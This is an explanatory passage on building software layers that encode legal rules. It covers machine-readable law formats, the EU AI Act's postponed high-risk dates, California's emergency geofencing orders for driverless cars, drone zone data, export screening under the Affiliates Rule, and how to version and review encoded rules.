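Governments publish much of their law in forms that software can read. Akoma Ntoso, an XML standard from OASIS, marks the parts of a legal document, such as articles and paragraphs, and can record when each was in force. The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) gives laws and their versions stable identifiers in a common format. For instance, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act has the identifier `reg/2026/1744/oj`, made up of the act's type, year and number, and a code for the Official Journal. A builder can attach such an identifier to a line of code and later look up whether the act is still in force.

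In the United States, software can fetch each day's notices from the Federal Register's website and the consolidated text of federal regulations from the online Code of Federal Regulations. Australia's Federal Register of Legislation and New Zealand's legislation website offer current and earlier versions of Acts.

The machine-readable copy is often not the authoritative one. Federal Register (2025) carries a warning that its XML edition does not provide legal notice to the public or judicial notice to the courts. In Australia and New Zealand, the official text is generally a PDF. Commercial copies may also be out of date. FindLaw's copy of California's law on emergency messages to driverless cars is dated 1 January 2025 and carries a warning that it may not be the latest version. An operator can use such sources to detect a change, but a person should compare the new text with the official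 edition before anyone encodes it.

These formats also don't express the law's meaning in a form that software can execute. The markup shows where subsection (b) of the Texas school bus rule begins, but not that it contains exceptions to subsection (a). Software can report that the text has changed, but a person still has to work out the legal effect.

The notice suspending the Affiliates Rule shows why this is hard to automate. The main text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspends all the changes made by the rule. But the notice also refers by number to twelve editing instructions that would take effect only in November 2026. The published notice does not contain these instructions, and their numbers go up to 29, although the original rule had only 17 instructions. When ArentFox Schiff tried to match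 the numbers to the original rule, the change to the Entity List came out as suspended, but the licence requirement for customers of unknown ownership did not. A program that applied the numbers literally would therefore have suspended only part of the rule, while a lawyer reading the whole notice would probably have concluded that the numbers were a mistake.

### The AI Act's moving dates

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025. The EU institutions reached a deal in May 2026, which The Decoder described in *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. The Council approved it on 29 June, as Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force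 three days later, less than a week before the original date.

An operator that had coded the old date had nine days from publication to replace it. Deleting the date in May because of the deal would have meant relying on a law that did not yet exist.

Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products, or safety components of products, under certain EU product laws. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

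The amendment delayed only part of the Act. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, though providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking synthetic content. The two bans added to Article 5 also took effect on 2 December. Each provision therefore needs its own start date field, because a single "AI Act start date" would give wrong verdicts whatever date it held.

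Some duties also depend on a system's history. A high-risk system that was on the market before its new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The relevant market date is when the first unit of that type and model came on the market. Two similar recruitment programs could have different duties on the same day in 2028, so the layer has to store both the launch date and the date of the last major redesign.

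### Two minutes to clear a street

California's emergency geofencing orders leave far less time. The state's emergency response rules for driverless cars have been in force since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. An emergency official, such as a dispatcher, police officer or firefighter, can send a manufacturer a message telling its cars to leave or avoid an area. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that a manufacturer may lose its permit, or have it limited, if its cars break the restriction.

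The builders have to code the general rule, "stay out of any active emergency zone", test it on invented zones and sign it off before any order arrives, because nobody can do all that in two minutes. Each real order then arrives as data. The software still has to interpret the order, because the law lets officials identify the place by address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means. It also has to confirm that the sender is entitled to give the order. The manufacturer can arrange this check in advance, because it has 30 business days to set up the connection after an official gives notice of wanting to use the system.

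The cars' update cycle adds to the delay. If the manufacturer takes 90 seconds to process an order and its cars fetch new data every five minutes, a car could enter the zone more than six minutes after the official sent the message. The manufacturer therefore needs to push the order to every car immediately.

If a car is already inside the zone, the layer has to treat leaving as a duty and stop the car only as a last resort. Stopping and waiting, the usual response to a prohibition, would keep the car in the way of the fire engines and violate the order, which requires it to leave.

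Each order states how long it lasts, and the official may extend it. Companies that commented on the California DMV's first draft thought it went further than the statute on this point. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department then changed the definition so that a zone lasts only for the initial or extended period the official gives. The layer can therefore drop a zone when its time runs out, as long as the car is still receiving messages. A car that has lost its connection may have missed an extension, so it should stay out of the zone until it has checked.

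### Who should maintain the data

The fire service is best placed to supply the data for an emergency zone because it knows where the fire is. Likewise, the state that creates a permanent drone zone is best placed to supply the data for it. EU member states already have to publish their zones, and the data include periods of validity, so software can remove a temporary restriction when it ends. Even so, fourteen countries in the DroneTrake survey had no data file, which left operators to buy the data or draw the zones from printed notices.

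DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, long kept its own map of restricted zones and built drones that would not take off in the most restricted ones until the pilot obtained an unlock from DJI. The map did not always match the official one, so a pilot could have the authority's permission and still be unable to take off. DJI switched to official data in much of Europe in 2024 and in the United States in January 2025. In the United States, it also replaced the blocks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

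DJI could have adopted official data without replacing blocks with warnings. Using official data removes restrictions that the law never imposed and makes the body that can correct errors responsible for them. Replacing a block with a warning weakens compliance, particularly among pilots who do not know the rules. DJI could defend that change by arguing that the pilot is legally responsible for the flight and can see the surroundings. A delivery company whose drones have no pilot watching cannot use that argument, so it should use the official zones and enforce them.

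For some rules, the state publishes no complete data. The US government's consolidated screening list will not include the companies that the Affiliates Rule covers, National Law Review notes. If one listed organisation owns 30% of a company and another owns 20%, the rule covers the company, but a search for its name finds nothing. Exporters have to research their customers' owners or buy the information. Most of the cost comes from this screening rather than from the licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the year's suspension to save only 245 licence applications. An exporter that cannot establish who owns a customer may still need a licence, so the layer should treat unknown ownership as a hold.

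An exporter that buys list data from a vendor keeps the legal duty to comply, even if it ships without a licence because the vendor delivered a list three days late. The contract should set a maximum delay, and the layer should log when each file arrives so that the exporter can prove a late delivery.

### From a change in the law to a new version

The operator can deal with most changes in seven steps:

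1. Monitor the sources for every encoded provision. A broken feed looks just like a quiet month, so the software should raise an alarm when a feed is silent for unusually long.
2. Triage each change by its start date and the harm a wrong verdict would do. A higher fine for passing a school bus needs no new code, whereas a new duty to stop may need it within days.
3. Recode the lines linked to the provision. If only a date, amount or boundary has changed, edit the data and leave the program alone.
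4. Test the new version with the old cases, and add one act just before the change starts and one just after.
5. Have a lawyer sign off the new text, its start date and the expected verdicts.
6. Release the version before it applies, with the start date inside it. Waymo needed twelve days to install its school bus fix on every car, but a new law starts for the whole fleet at the same moment.
7. Roll back if the new version misbehaves.

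Rolling back is more dangerous for legal rules than for ordinary software, because an earlier version may work perfectly but contain a rule that the legislature has since repealed. The builders should therefore keep the program separate from the legal data, so that they can restore an older program without restoring older law. If the new rule itself was encoded wrongly, no earlier version is correct. The layer then has to hold the actions that the rule affects until the builders have repaired it, while other actions continue.

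The Affiliates Rule also shows why a shorter review process is useful for small changes. Only a date changed in November 2026. A lawyer and a second person could have confirmed the change within an hour if the date was stored as data and the tests for both outcomes were ready.

### When rules are past their review date

Each encoded rule should have a review date, by which somebody must confirm that it still matches the law. If that date passes without confirmation, the rule may or may not still match the law, whereas a provision's expiry date marks a known change in the law.

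If the system then denied every action, it could do serious harm. A robotaxi would stop in the emergency zone it had to leave, and a bank's agent would refuse payments that the law obliges the bank to make. But if it carried on as before, it could fly a drone through a restricted zone that the authority had created the previous week.

How quickly a rule becomes unreliable depends on how often it changes. If changes come at random, on average every m days, the probability of at least one change within t days is:

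```
P(changed) = 1 − e^(−t/m)
```

| Time since last check | Statute amended every five years | Zone map that changes every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05% | 9.5% |
| 30 days | 1.6% | 95% |

A month after its last check, the statute is almost certainly still correct, so it can be reviewed every few weeks. The map is almost certainly wrong by then and needs checking several times a day. The formula is only a starting point, because new laws often take effect on dates such as 1 January, and a review just before such a date is more useful than one just after.

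The layer can keep using a rule that changes slowly for a short, fixed period after its review date while it alerts the person responsible. If the rule changes quickly, the layer should hold new actions that depend on it. Existing prohibitions should stay in place in both cases, because missing a repeal usually causes a delay, while missing a new ban leads to a breach. Actions already under way should be handled separately. For example, a drone in the air with an outdated map should finish its flight or land, whichever keeps it longer in places unlikely to be restricted, and should not take off again.

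An overdue rule can put every flight in a country on hold at once, which would give reviewers more holds than they could handle. Reviewers also wouldn't know whether the map was current, so asking them to approve each flight would be pointless. The layer should send a single request to the person who maintains the rule. Once that person has confirmed or replaced the rule, the layer can evaluate all the waiting flights again.
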